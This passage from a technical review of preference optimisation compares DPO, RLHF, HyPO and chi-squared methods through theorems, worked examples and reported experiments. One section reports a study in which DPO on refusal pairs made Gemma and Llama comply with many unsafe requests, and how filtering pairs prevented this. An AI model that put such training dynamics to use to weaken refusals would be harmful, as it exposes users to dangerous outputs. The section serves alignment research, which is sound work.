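| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 4.1 | Gives y3 zero probability in the example | No restrictions | DPO has extra solutions |
| The same comparison without zeros | Gives every response some probability | No restrictions | The solution sets are equal |
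| Fisch and colleagues, Corollary 1 | Gives every response some probability | One parameter per response, pairs that do not overlap | Some DPO solutions neglect every winner |
| Swamy and colleagues, Theorem 2.2 | Absent; an entropy term replaces the KL penalty | Reward models and policies represent the same rewards | Offline and online optima are equal |
| Swamy and colleagues, Theorem 2.3 | Present, with β = 1 | The same, and the model can represent the best policy | DPO and RLHF optima are equal |

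Together, they imply that RLHF has the same degenerate solutions. If a reward model can represent any reward function, it can fit every comparison and still give its highest score to a response that appears in none of them.

DPO and RLHF can have the same set of solutions and still produce different results. For simplicity, Swamy and colleagues assume in their proofs that each loss has a single minimiser, and they note that the argument otherwise applies to whole sets of minimisers. A loss on preference data can have many minimisers. In the example with three votes to one, the solutions of both DPO and RLHF form the family (0.75c, 0.25c, 1 − c), so DPO could end at c = 0.01 and RLHF at c = 0.8 without violating the equivalence. In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, online training did better than offline training even though they matched the models and the data as closely as they could.

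### Where gradient descent goes

To find out which solution training selects, we have to follow the parameters. The easiest case is again a model with a separate score for each response. Let the scores z1, z2 and z3 of three responses start at zero, so that the reference policy gives each response a third, and suppose that the only comparison is between y1 and y2. Each step then raises z1 by as much as it lowers z2 and leaves z3 alone. With β = 1, training passes through these policies:

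| Scores (z1, z2, z3) | y1 | y2 | y3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.693 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.127 |
| (2, −2, 0) | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| (4, −4, 0) | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

The limit is (1, 0, 0), the policy that a user would want. Bad policies with equally low losses still exist. One is (0.01, 0.00018, 0.99), which matches the loss in the third row, but training never gets near it. Because z1 rises exactly as fast as z2 falls, the product of the probabilities of y1 and y2, divided by the square of the probability of y3, stays at 1 throughout training. This ratio is about 0.000002 for the bad policy.

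The same thing happens in the setting of Fisch and colleagues, if the policy's parameters are one score per response and every training step uses the whole dataset. All margins start at zero and obey the same equation, so they stay equal as they grow. At each step, every winner's score rises by the same amount and every loser's score falls by that amount. The probability of every winner therefore increases at each step, and in the limit the winners share all the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. So degenerate solutions exist, as the corollary proves, but gradient descent from the reference policy doesn't reach them, even under the corollary's assumptions.

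Suppose RLHF's reward model also keeps a separate score for each response, starting at zero, and its second stage finds the exact optimum. RLHF and DPO then select the same solution, as well as having the same solution sets. The reward model and DPO's implicit reward follow the same gradient, except that each DPO step is β² times as large at the same learning rate. Whenever the two reach the same rewards, they yield the same policy. This holds for any collection of comparisons, including overlapping pairs. The differences that experimenters observe between DPO and RLHF must therefore come from something that this case leaves out.

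With plain gradient descent, a smaller β makes the log-probability gap between y1 and y2 grow more slowly at first but eventually become larger. If training time is measured as the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate, the gap after 10 units is 2.9 with β = 1 and 1.0 with β = 0.1. After 1,000 units it is 7.6 with β = 1 and 29 with β = 0.1, because with the smaller β the gap grows much further before the gradient weakens. Zeng and colleagues note that AdamW is the usual optimiser for language models. It rescales gradients, which should reduce the early difference.

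### What the solution set leaves out

Even with independent scores, the result depends on when training stops. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response y1 a probability of 0.01, the dispreferred y2 0.90 and the uncompared y3 0.09. Gradient descent still raises z1 and lowers z2 by equal amounts:

| Log-probability gap has widened by | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
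| 4 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.004 | 0.06 |

The probability of y2 falls faster than that of y1 rises, so the probability of y3 more than triples before falling again. It peaks at about 32%, when y1 and y2 are equally likely. A theory of minimisers describes only the end of this process, when the probability of y3 is zero. Real runs may stop near the middle, given that Mouiche and Bahi measured a widening of 4.2 for Qwen1.5-7B.

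The observed drop in the probability of preferred responses also happens long before the loss approaches its limit. In the same study, Pythia-410M reached an average margin of 1.45, so its average loss was still at least 0.21. By then the log-probability of preferred responses had already fallen by 11.9. A theorem about policies with a loss near zero cannot explain such an early drop. The independent scores cannot explain it either, because with them the preferred response never becomes less likely, even with the lopsided reference policy.

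Responses share weights in a real model, so an update meant for y1 and y2 also changes the probability of y3 and may lower that of y1. The theorems about solution sets don't cover how much a step on one response changes the probability of another, although this determines the path that training takes. Fisch and colleagues let responses share parameters for the words they contain and showed that DPO then lowers an upper bound on the probability of the preferred response.

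Sharing parameters also breaks the match between DPO and RLHF. A reward model may score an uncompared response by its resemblance to responses in the data, while a policy changes that response's probability through updates to individual tokens. Two networks can therefore fit the same comparisons equally well and still treat y3 differently, even if they have the same architecture. Swamy and colleagues started both from the same SFT model and added only a single layer to make the global reward model, but the two still compute a response's reward differently. Because the solution sets are equal, each network could have ended up scoring y3 as the other does, but this equality doesn't determine which score either will learn.

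## The view that the data leave too many responses unconstrained

A 50-token summary drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^235 forms, and a preference dataset typically compares only two of them for each prompt. If training moves probability to a third, nothing in the data penalises the shift. According to the coverage explanation, this gap causes DPO's failures. RLHF trains its reward model on the same comparisons, but it also samples from the policy as it changes, so it can at least detect when the policy starts to write things the reference policy would not. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalises this intuition in theorems that separate the two methods.

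### Global and partial coverage

Song and colleagues assume that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset, so coverage depends on what that policy is likely to write. Global coverage means that some constant C satisfies π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every policy π, prompt x and response y. Since one possible policy always writes y, the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Partial coverage requires such a limit, C_ε, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most ε.

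The constants matter because they multiply errors in the learned reward, which for DPO is the implicit reward. Let e be the root-mean-square error on responses drawn from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that the DPO policy falls short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective by at most a multiple of C·e. For RLHF the shortfall is at most a multiple of C_ε·e, with ε = 2R'/β, where R' is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. ε takes this value because moving away from the reference policy can gain at most 2R' in reward, so the optimal policy's KL penalty cannot exceed 2R'.

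### A DPO policy that is accurate on the data and still fails

Song and colleagues use an example with three responses to show that DPO needs global coverage. The reference policy gives nonzero probability only to y1 and y2. They start from the RLHF optimum for the true reward, multiply the probabilities of y1 and y2 by the same factor, and give the remaining probability to y3. With β = 0.1, lowering both implicit rewards by 0.01 multiplies both probabilities by 0.905, so y3 receives 9.5%. The margin between y1 and y2 doesn't change, so the DPO loss stays at its minimum, and the implicit reward is within 0.01 of the true reward on both responses. But the KL divergence is infinite because the reference policy gives y3 zero probability, so the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

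This example improves on the one from Xu and colleagues, which needs unbounded rewards and noise-free preferences. But it still relies on a reference probability of exactly zero, and the infinite loss comes entirely from the KL penalty, so the objective would be minus infinity even if y3 were an excellent response.

A milder version of the problem remains when the reference policy gives y3 a tiny but nonzero probability. If that probability is 10^−40, the penalty is about 0.85 units of reward. The implicit reward of y3 is then about 9, which may be badly wrong, but the error barely affects an average over the reference policy's responses. So a DPO policy can be accurate on the responses the data cover and still, a tenth of the time, produce a response that the reference policy would almost never write.

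RLHF could make the same mistake if its reward model gave y3 such a high score. Song and colleagues acknowledge this but exclude it by assuming that scores are bounded, because practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards. RLHF's theoretical advantage depends on this assumption, as it does with the solution sets.

### Why the KL penalty does not reach unseen responses

RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses that the policy generates. In the milder example, roughly one sample in ten would be y3, whose log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), is about 90. Any method that computes the penalty on fresh samples would soon sample y3 and lower its probability. If the policy generated y3 once in a million responses, sampling would probably miss it, but most users would probably never see it either.

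DPO uses the formula for the penalised optimum but evaluates the log-ratios only at y+ and y-, so nothing in the loss limits the log-ratio of a third response, y3. The derivation guarantees the right policy if the implicit reward matches the true reward on every response, up to a constant for each prompt. Training on comparisons can at best make the implicit reward accurate on average over the kind of responses in the data.

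Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds the missing KL term. At each step, it computes the usual DPO loss on offline comparisons and estimates the KL divergence on new responses from the current policy. In their implementation, the policy generates two responses per prompt, and the KL term lowers the probability of the one with the larger log-ratio and raises the probability of the other. The new responses need no labels, so HyPO requires neither a reward model nor a critic.

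They compared the two methods on Reddit summarisation, training each for one epoch with β = 0.05 and three random seeds:

| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | Reward model score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

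HyPO's policies stayed closer to the reference and won more often, although Song and colleagues report that PPO still does better. Since HyPO received no new preference information, the gain must come from regularisation. It is less clear that the gain is related to the coverage theorem. The reward model gave the 2.8B DPO model's summaries an average score of 2.43, so R' is at least that large, and the theorem's limit of 2R'/β is at least 97. The DPO policy's KL was 69, already below that limit. The paper's guarantee for an idealised HyPO, which simply forbids a KL above the limit, therefore also applies to that DPO run.

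A simpler explanation is that DPO had trained past its best point. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that DPO's win rate on this task rises and then falls as KL divergence increases. A DPO run stopped at HyPO's level of KL, or given a larger β, would help distinguish these explanations, but Song and colleagues don't report one.

The chat results are harder to interpret because HyPO also had a length penalty in this experiment, which DPO lacked. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of a fixed model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but only to 8.09 with HyPO. HyPO took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO.

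### A stronger penalty without new samples

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, asked whether offline training alone could cope with limited data. No algorithm can help if the dataset lacks the necessary information, but they argue that DPO also uses the available information badly, because KL divergence is a poor measure of how far a policy can move before its learned reward becomes unreliable.

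Suppose the reference policy produces some response once in a million times, and a new policy produces it 10% of the time. The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference can be only about 1.06. Now suppose the learned reward is exact on every other response but 10 too high on this one. Its root-mean-square error is 0.01 under the reference policy, but its average error under the new policy is 1, a hundred times as large.

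Huang and colleagues measure this risk with a coverage coefficient, C^π, the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. In the example, the coefficient is about 10,000, and the error grew by its square root, a factor of 100. The coefficient equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. A chi-squared penalty therefore directly limits how much reward errors can grow, whereas the coefficient can be huge even when the KL divergence is modest.

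Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) replaces the implicit reward in the DPO loss, β log z, with β(z + log z), where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It also clips the margin to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible true reward. The z term comes from a chi-squared penalty and the log z term from a KL penalty. The KL penalty is needed because the chi-squared penalty alone can set probabilities to exactly zero, which invalidates the algebra that converts rewards into policies.

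The change makes the loss depend on more than the log-probability gap. In an earlier example, DPO gave the same loss, 0.644, to a policy that raised y+ from 0.2 to 0.544 and to one that lowered it to 0.010. With the same β of 0.1, χPO gives the first policy a loss of 0.566 and the second 0.643. The second policy could still reach the lower loss by reducing y- further, so bad solutions remain possible. But χPO limits more tightly how much the optimal policy can favour a response. Ignoring constants, a response's probability can grow by a factor of at most 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) for DPO. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and about 22,000.

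The guarantee, Theorem 3.1, assumes that the reference policy wrote the n comparisons, that the model can represent the optimal penalised policy, and that implicit rewards are bounded. For a suitable β, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's true expected reward falls short of that of any chosen policy π* by at most a multiple of

√(C^π* log(|Π|/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. Only the coverage of π* appears in this bound. If the data cover one good policy well, χPO does nearly as well as that policy, even if the data cover others badly. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, so with enough data the result can't be much worse than the starting point. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class.

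The multiple can be large because it includes a factor of e^(2R), which comes from the flattening of the logistic function. When the rewards of two responses differ by 6, increasing the higher one by 1 raises its chance of winning only from 99.8% to 99.9%. Comparisons therefore provide little information about the size of large reward differences. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry model itself, and it affects separate reward models too.

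### What caution costs

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. Half the time, the reference policy produces a0, which has a reward of 0.5. It produces a1 and a2 with probability 1/(2n) each. One of these two has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner considers only the two ways of assigning those rewards. The remaining probability goes to a3, which has a reward of 0.

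With 100 comparisons, about 13% of datasets contain neither a1 nor a2. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well. Suppose that a1 is the good response but the learner settles on a2. The formulas for the two optimal policies then give these results:

| Policy | Probability of a0 | Probability of a2 | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
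| DPO, β = 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

With β = 0.1, DPO ends up worse than the reference policy. It also lowers the probability of a0, the best response in the data, so the example reproduces likelihood displacement. Doubling β mostly corrects this in the example, but Huang and colleagues show that even with the best β, DPO's shortfall shrinks far more slowly than χPO's as n grows.

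The result depends on the learner guessing wrong. If it had guessed right, DPO with β = 0.1 would have written the best response 60% of the time and earned 0.80, while χPO would have earned 0.50. If both guesses are equally likely, DPO averages 0.50 and χPO 0.48. So in this example, χPO protects against a wrong guess but earns slightly less on average.

This approach, called pessimism, scores each policy by the least favourable reward model that the data still allow. The χPO loss is implicitly pessimistic because it penalises policies that rely on poorly covered responses. Fisch and colleagues, who also described the degenerate minimisers of the DPO loss, apply pessimism explicitly with a family of reward models. Suppose two reward models both score y1 above y2, but one gives 5 to y3, which appears in no comparison, and the other gives it −5. A policy trained on the first model alone would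 favour y3, but one trained to maximise the worse of its two scores would avoid it.

In Fisch and colleagues' method, each reward model corresponds to one RLHF optimum, and training aims to reach the optimum closest to the reference policy. The loss applies their distillation method to the reward model in the family that the policy currently matches best, again with the penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π). They state a theorem that this closest optimum is also the best policy in the worst case, provided the family includes averages of its members. For example, if the family contains only two reward models, and they disagree about y1 and y2 in exactly opposite ways, the best policy in the worst case is the reference policy, which is not the optimum for either model.

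Fisch and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with a deliberate bias towards length. They relabelled the comparisons using a reward model that they treated as the true judge, then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The family consisted of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different share of wins for longer summaries. The distilled policies performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data, particularly with pessimism.

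This supports pessimism more than it supports the coverage explanation. The biased datasets contained both long and short summaries, but the choice of pairs created a misleading link between length and quality. The five reward models also differed in exactly the property that the experiment manipulated, and a practitioner would not usually know that property in advance.

Huang and colleagues doubt that the added penalty is enough in general. Up to a constant, KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the loss for imitating samples from the reference policy, so adding it to DPO amounts to adding an SFT loss. They prove that this combination lacks χPO's guarantee unless the set of representable policies satisfies a convexity condition, which language models don't meet. They prove that it fails on the four-response example too.

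### From worst cases to ordinary runs

Like the theorems about solution sets, these results concern what could go wrong. Song and colleagues' construction shows that some policy fits the data and fails badly, and Huang and colleagues' example assumes an unlucky guess, but neither shows that training tends to produce a bad policy. In the case with a separate score for each response, DPO and RLHF selected the same policy, however poor the coverage. Poor coverage allows a bad solution, but something else has to cause training to shift probability towards it.

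Comparing the two coverage constants is also less informative than it looks, because both can be astronomically large. Of the 10^235 possible summaries, at least one has a reference probability of 10^−235 or less, so the global constant C is at least 10^235. A policy that writes such a summary 0.37% of the time has a KL divergence below 2, but its ratio π/π_ref for that summary is about 10^232. If policies are unrestricted, C_ε is at least that large. Song and colleagues recognise that a bounded KL can allow enormous ratios, and they assume that C_ε is reasonably small. Without some restriction on how a real language model can generalise, both bounds are almost uninformative about it.

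Generalisation can also shift probability towards good responses that the data do not cover. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each with 16 numerical features that determined its reward, and drew 10,000 comparisons from only 50 of them. The best response was not among those 50. Under both DPO and online reinforcement learning, the probability of preferred responses fell while that of the best response rose. The comparisons were enough to identify the preferred features, and the best response had more of them, so covering the features can matter more than covering the responses.

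In a second simulation, Song and colleagues removed the shared features, gave 500 responses independent rewards, and compared only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half, which they present as a failure to generalise. But missing data alone can't produce this result if training uses plain gradient descent from a uniform reference policy, as the first simulation did. Each step raises one covered score by as much as it lowers another, so the covered scores still sum to zero. The uncovered responses start with half the total probability, and their share cannot rise while that sum stays at zero. Some other detail of the run must have caused the increase.

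Song and colleagues describe their analysis as purely statistical and complementary to work on optimisation. HyPO still performs worse than online RLHF, which they take as a sign that the theory may be incomplete, and they suggest that a separate reward model might generalise better. If coverage were the main cause, offline DPO should catch up with online training once its dataset contains the responses that online training generates. Yunhao Tang and colleagues tested this prediction in 2024.

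## The view that similar response pairs push probability to the wrong responses

If poor coverage only makes bad solutions possible, shared weights may lead training to them. A step that widens the gap between y+ and y- also changes the scores of responses outside the data. Razin and colleagues argue that this effect causes likelihood displacement, and that it is strongest when the two responses in a pair are similar.

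### How a comparison of two responses can favour a third

To score possible next tokens, a language model first turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector W of the same length, and the token's score is the inner product ⟨W, h⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries.

Consider three one-token responses, with output vectors (2, 0.2) for y1, (2, −0.2) for y2 and (0, 2) for y3. Suppose that training changes only the hidden embedding, which starts at (1, 0), and that the data contain one comparison, in which y1 beat y2. The log-probability gap between y1 and y2 is ⟨W1 − W2, h⟩, which is 0.4 times the second entry of h. The gradient therefore points along (0, 1) throughout training. But raising the second entry by 1 adds only 0.2 to the score of y1, while it adds 2 to the score of y3. With β = 1,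 the results are these:

| Hidden embedding | y1 | y2 | y3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the start | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.693 |
| (1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.513 |
| (1, 2) | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.371 |
| (1, 5) | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.127 |
| (5, 2), never reached | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.001 | 0.371 |

The loss falls at every step, and further training sends the probability of y3 to 1. Some good policies have equally low losses. The policy in the last row has the same loss as the one at (1, 2). Along the line (2k, k), the probability of y1 approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero as k grows. Gradient descent doesn't find these policies because y1 and y2 have the same first entry, so changing the first entry of h would not widen the gap.

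Probability moves to y3 because y1 and y2 are similar. The part their output vectors share cancels out of the gradient, and the small remainder happens to point towards y3. If y2 had the output vector (−2, −0.2) instead, the gradient would point mostly along the first entry. Widening the gap by the same 0.8 would then raise y1 from 0.87 to 0.91 and lower y3 from 0.12 to 0.09.

The result also depends on holding the output vectors fixed. If they are also trained, each step adds a multiple of h to the output vector of y1, subtracts the same amount from that of y2 and leaves that of y3 unchanged. This raises the score of y1 directly. With small steps and the same learning rate for all parameters, the probability of y1 reaches 0.65 by the time the gap is 0.8, and that of y3 stays at 0.06, so the displacement disappears. It returns if the output vectors are ten times longer and the hidden embedding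 is ten times shorter. This rescaling keeps the starting probabilities the same, but changes to h now dominate, and at a gap of 0.8 the policy again gives y1 a probability of 0.16 and y3 0.77. Shared parameters can therefore lead training to a bad minimiser, depending on the geometry and relative scale of the vectors.

A reward model could make the same mistake. Suppose it scores each response by the inner product of the same fixed output vector with a trainable vector that starts at zero. Training on the comparison moves the trainable vector along (0, 1), so y3 gets ten times the reward of y1, and RLHF with β = 1 produces the same policies as DPO. Real reward models compute their scores differently, so they may generalise better or worse than this one. But the mechanism alone does not explain why DPO would do worse than RLHF.

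### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give a general condition for a fall. Let g+ and g- be the gradients of log π(y+|x) and log π(y-|x). After one small step on a single pair, with learning rate η, the probability of y+ changes by

ηβσ(−m) π(y+|x) (‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g-⟩).

The term ‖g+‖² comes from pushing the preferred response y+ up, and ⟨g+, g-⟩ is the side effect of pushing y- down. y+ becomes less likely when the second term is larger than the first. Since an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, g- must be longer than g+ and point in a similar direction for this to happen. Two similar responses with equally long gradients would not make y+ less likely.

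Jian and colleagues tracked both quantities while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The probability of the preferred response rose slowly and then fell, and the expression in brackets changed from positive to negative. In the example above, the probability of y1 also rises, from 0.468 to about 0.472, before it drops. We learn little about the cause from this agreement, because the formula follows from calculus for any model and any small step. To explain the fall, we have to identify what makes ⟨g+, g-⟩ large.

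### The three theorems

Razin and colleagues answer this for a simplified network. They treat the hidden embedding of every token sequence as a free parameter, trained alongside the output vectors, and let the learning rate become very small. Theorem 1 covers one prompt with one-token responses. It states that the log-probability of y+ changes more negatively the larger this sum is:

⟨W+, W-⟩ + Σ π(z|x) ⟨W_z, W+ − W-⟩, summed over all other tokens z.

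The term ⟨W+, W-⟩ measures how closely the output vectors of the two responses align. The rest of the sum measures how far other likely tokens point in the direction that widens the gap. In the example, ⟨W+, W-⟩ stays at 3.96, while the rest grows from 0.05 at the start to 0.62 at (1, 2), because y3 gains weight as it becomes more likely. The full derivative also has terms that push upward, which grow with the squared lengths of W+, W- and h, so a large sum makes a fall more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

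Theorem 2 concerns where the probability goes. Apart from an amount that is the same for every z, the rate of change of log π(z|x) is proportional to

⟨W_z, W+ − W-⟩.

So among the other tokens, the one whose output vector has the largest inner product with W+ − W- gains the most in relative terms. Directions in the space of output vectors often correspond to meanings. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, and subtracting one vector from the other can remove much of it. The difference may then align better with "Yes" than with "No". Razin and colleagues found that a large part of W+ − W- is often perpendicular to W+, as this account requires.

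Theorem 3 extends the analysis to responses of many tokens. Write h+_k for the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the kth token of y+, and h-_j for the one from which it predicts the jth token of y-. In addition to the effects in Theorem 1, the log-probability of y+ changes more negatively the larger this quantity is:

Σ a_kj ⟨h+_k, h-_j⟩ − Σ b_kj ⟨h+_k, h+_j⟩, summed over all pairs of positions k and j.

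The coefficients a_kj and b_kj depend on the model's next-token probabilities and lie between −2 and 2. Hidden embeddings matter because a token has the same output vector wherever it occurs. When DPO makes a token of y- less likely, it shifts output vectors along the hidden embedding at that position. This also changes scores at any position with a similar hidden embedding, including positions in y+.

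In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined, the coefficients were mostly positive. They set them all to 1 and obtained the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = ⟨H+, H-⟩ − ‖H+‖²,

where H+ and H- are the sums of the hidden embeddings along each response. The score has the same form as the condition from Jian and colleagues, with the sign reversed and H+ and H- in place of the gradients. If H+ is (3, 1), an H- of (4, 1) gives a score of 3, and an H- of (1, 3) gives −4. Computing the scores takes one pass of the dataset through the model, with no training.

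For one-token responses, CHES is always zero because the model predicts both tokens from the same hidden embedding. "No" over "Never" therefore gets the same score as "Yes" over "No". Any difference between such pairs must come from the output vectors, which CHES doesn't include.

### One prompt and one token

The runs with "Yes" over "No" and "No" over "Never" belong to a larger set that used Persona, a dataset of statements with which the model has to agree or disagree. Razin and colleagues gave each model one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens before DPO. The figures are again averages over ten single-prompt runs, at the preferred token's lowest point in each:

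| Model | Comparison | Probability of preferred token | Notable gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

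These runs weaken several rival explanations. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists proposed causes of displacement, including the initial SFT model, the presence of many training examples and limited model capacity. With one prompt and one token, no other examples could interfere, and fitting a single comparison needs very little capacity. Razin and colleagues found similar falls in probability in models without SFT, and with the IPO loss. So none of these factors is necessary for displacement, although any of them could make it worse.

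The results on similarity are mixed. Tokens with a different meaning gained notable probability only when the two responses had similar meanings, as Theorem 2 would suggest. But the drop was not consistently larger for similar responses. For Llama-3-8B, it was larger for "Yes" over "No", which are opposites, than for "Sure" over "Yes". For Gemma-2B, the two drops were nearly equal.

The high starting probabilities may explain part of this. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1, so g+ is very short for a preferred token at 0.99. Even modest alignment between g+ and the gradient of an unlikely dispreferred token can then lower the preferred token's probability, which also has much more room to fall than to rise.

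### Ranking the pairs in a real dataset

To test CHES on longer responses, Razin and colleagues scored every pair in UltraFeedback and selected five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a model on each subset three times and measured how the log-probability of the preferred responses changed. For every model, CHES ranked the subsets in exactly the same order as displacement did. The log-probability of preferred responses fell sharply in the highest-scoring subset and rose in the lowest. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, and with the IPO loss.

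Two other measures of similarity did much worse: edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had linked to the problem, and the inner product between the last hidden embeddings of the two responses. In almost all the subsets chosen with these measures, the preferred responses became more likely on average. So in this setup displacement came mainly from particular pairs and was not the normal result of DPO.

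CHES may predict displacement partly because it reflects response length. High-scoring pairs often had a longer dispreferred response, and low-scoring pairs often had a longer preferred one. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so each extra token in y- tends to raise the score. A longer response also tends to have a gradient with a larger norm, and the probability of y+ can fall only if g- has a larger norm than g+. Comparing CHES with the plain difference in length would settle whether length explains part of its predictive power, but comparing it with edit distance does not.

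### Training a model to refuse

The strongest evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct safer. Both models already refused most unsafe requests. The researchers had each model write two responses to prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a separate reward model to choose when both responses had the same label.

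After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on test prompts. Llama had been trained only to refuse, but it now complied with two-thirds of the unsafe requests. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The log-probability of the preferred refusals fell, and at least some of the probability they lost went to harmful answers.

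Neither stale data nor a lack of coverage in the usual sense explains this result. Each model had written its own training responses. Llama had already failed to refuse in about a quarter of cases, so the reference policy gave non-refusals a substantial probability. A minority of the training pairs also compared refusals directly with non-refusals.

Razin and colleagues then tried three changes. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES. The second was to add an SFT term that rewards a high probability for y+. The third was to replace the data with human-labelled responses from a range of other models. Filtering and the SFT term both prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more. With the human-labelled responses, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not fall.

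The filter worked about as well when it kept up to 15% of the pairs as when it kept 5%, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again. Most of the high-scoring pairs consisted of two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a model became safer when they dropped pairs of two unsafe responses.

The filter may also have worked simply by keeping the comparisons that were relevant to the goal, since a pair of two refusals contains no information about whether to refuse. The experiment doesn't show that filtering by CHES works better than keeping only the pairs whose responses the judge labelled differently. But irrelevant pairs alone would explain only a failure to improve, not a fall of 41 percentage points. Something must have made the model less likely to refuse, and the side effect described in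 the theorems is a plausible cause. The theory didn't predict that the probability would go to harmful answers, because CHES doesn't identify which responses gain probability.

### A model that ignores word order

Fisch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a simple bag-of-words policy, which draws every token independently from a single distribution. The probability of a response therefore depends only on how often each token appears in it. Training on one pair of equally long responses raises a token's score in proportion to how much more often it occurs in y+ than in y-.

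Suppose the vocabulary is "very", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first, and "very good" beat "very bad". The word "very" occurs equally often in both, so its score never changes:

| Log-probability gap | "very good" | "very bad" | "good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.000006 | 0.96 |

The upper bound in Proposition 2 starts at 1, well above the true probability of the preferred response, so the probability of "very good" can rise at first. Gradient descent never raises the bound, and in this example the bound falls towards zero, which eventually forces that probability down. By Proposition 3, the response that gains at the expense of y+ consists entirely of the token whose count in y+ most exceeds its count in the dispreferred response. In this example, that response is "good good".

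Fisch and colleagues add that the decline is faster when y+ and y- are similar. A run stopped early enough to protect similar pairs may therefore learn too little from the distinct ones. A language model would usually avoid "good good" because it conditions each word on the previous ones, but the example still shows how training can exaggerate the difference between two responses and lose what they have in common.

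### Which solution training approaches

The theorems of Razin and colleagues describe the direction of change at one moment, not the final policy. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse the end of training by approximating each log-probability as a linear function of the parameters near their starting values. The margin of pair i then becomes

m_i ≈ ⟨Φ_i, Δθ⟩, with Φ_i = β(g+_i − g-_i),

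where Δθ is the change in the parameters since the start and the gradients are those at the start. Under this approximation, DPO is logistic regression, one of the best-understood problems in machine learning.

Suppose that some change in the parameters would give every pair a positive margin. The loss then has no finite minimiser, and the parameters keep growing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, for logistic regression in general, their direction still settles on one solution, the maximum-margin direction. For DPO this is the unit vector u that makes the smallest ⟨u, Φ_i⟩ as large as possible, so moving a given distance along u increases the worst margin more than moving the same distance in any other direction. This tendency to select one solution among many, even though no term in the loss favours it, is called implicit bias.

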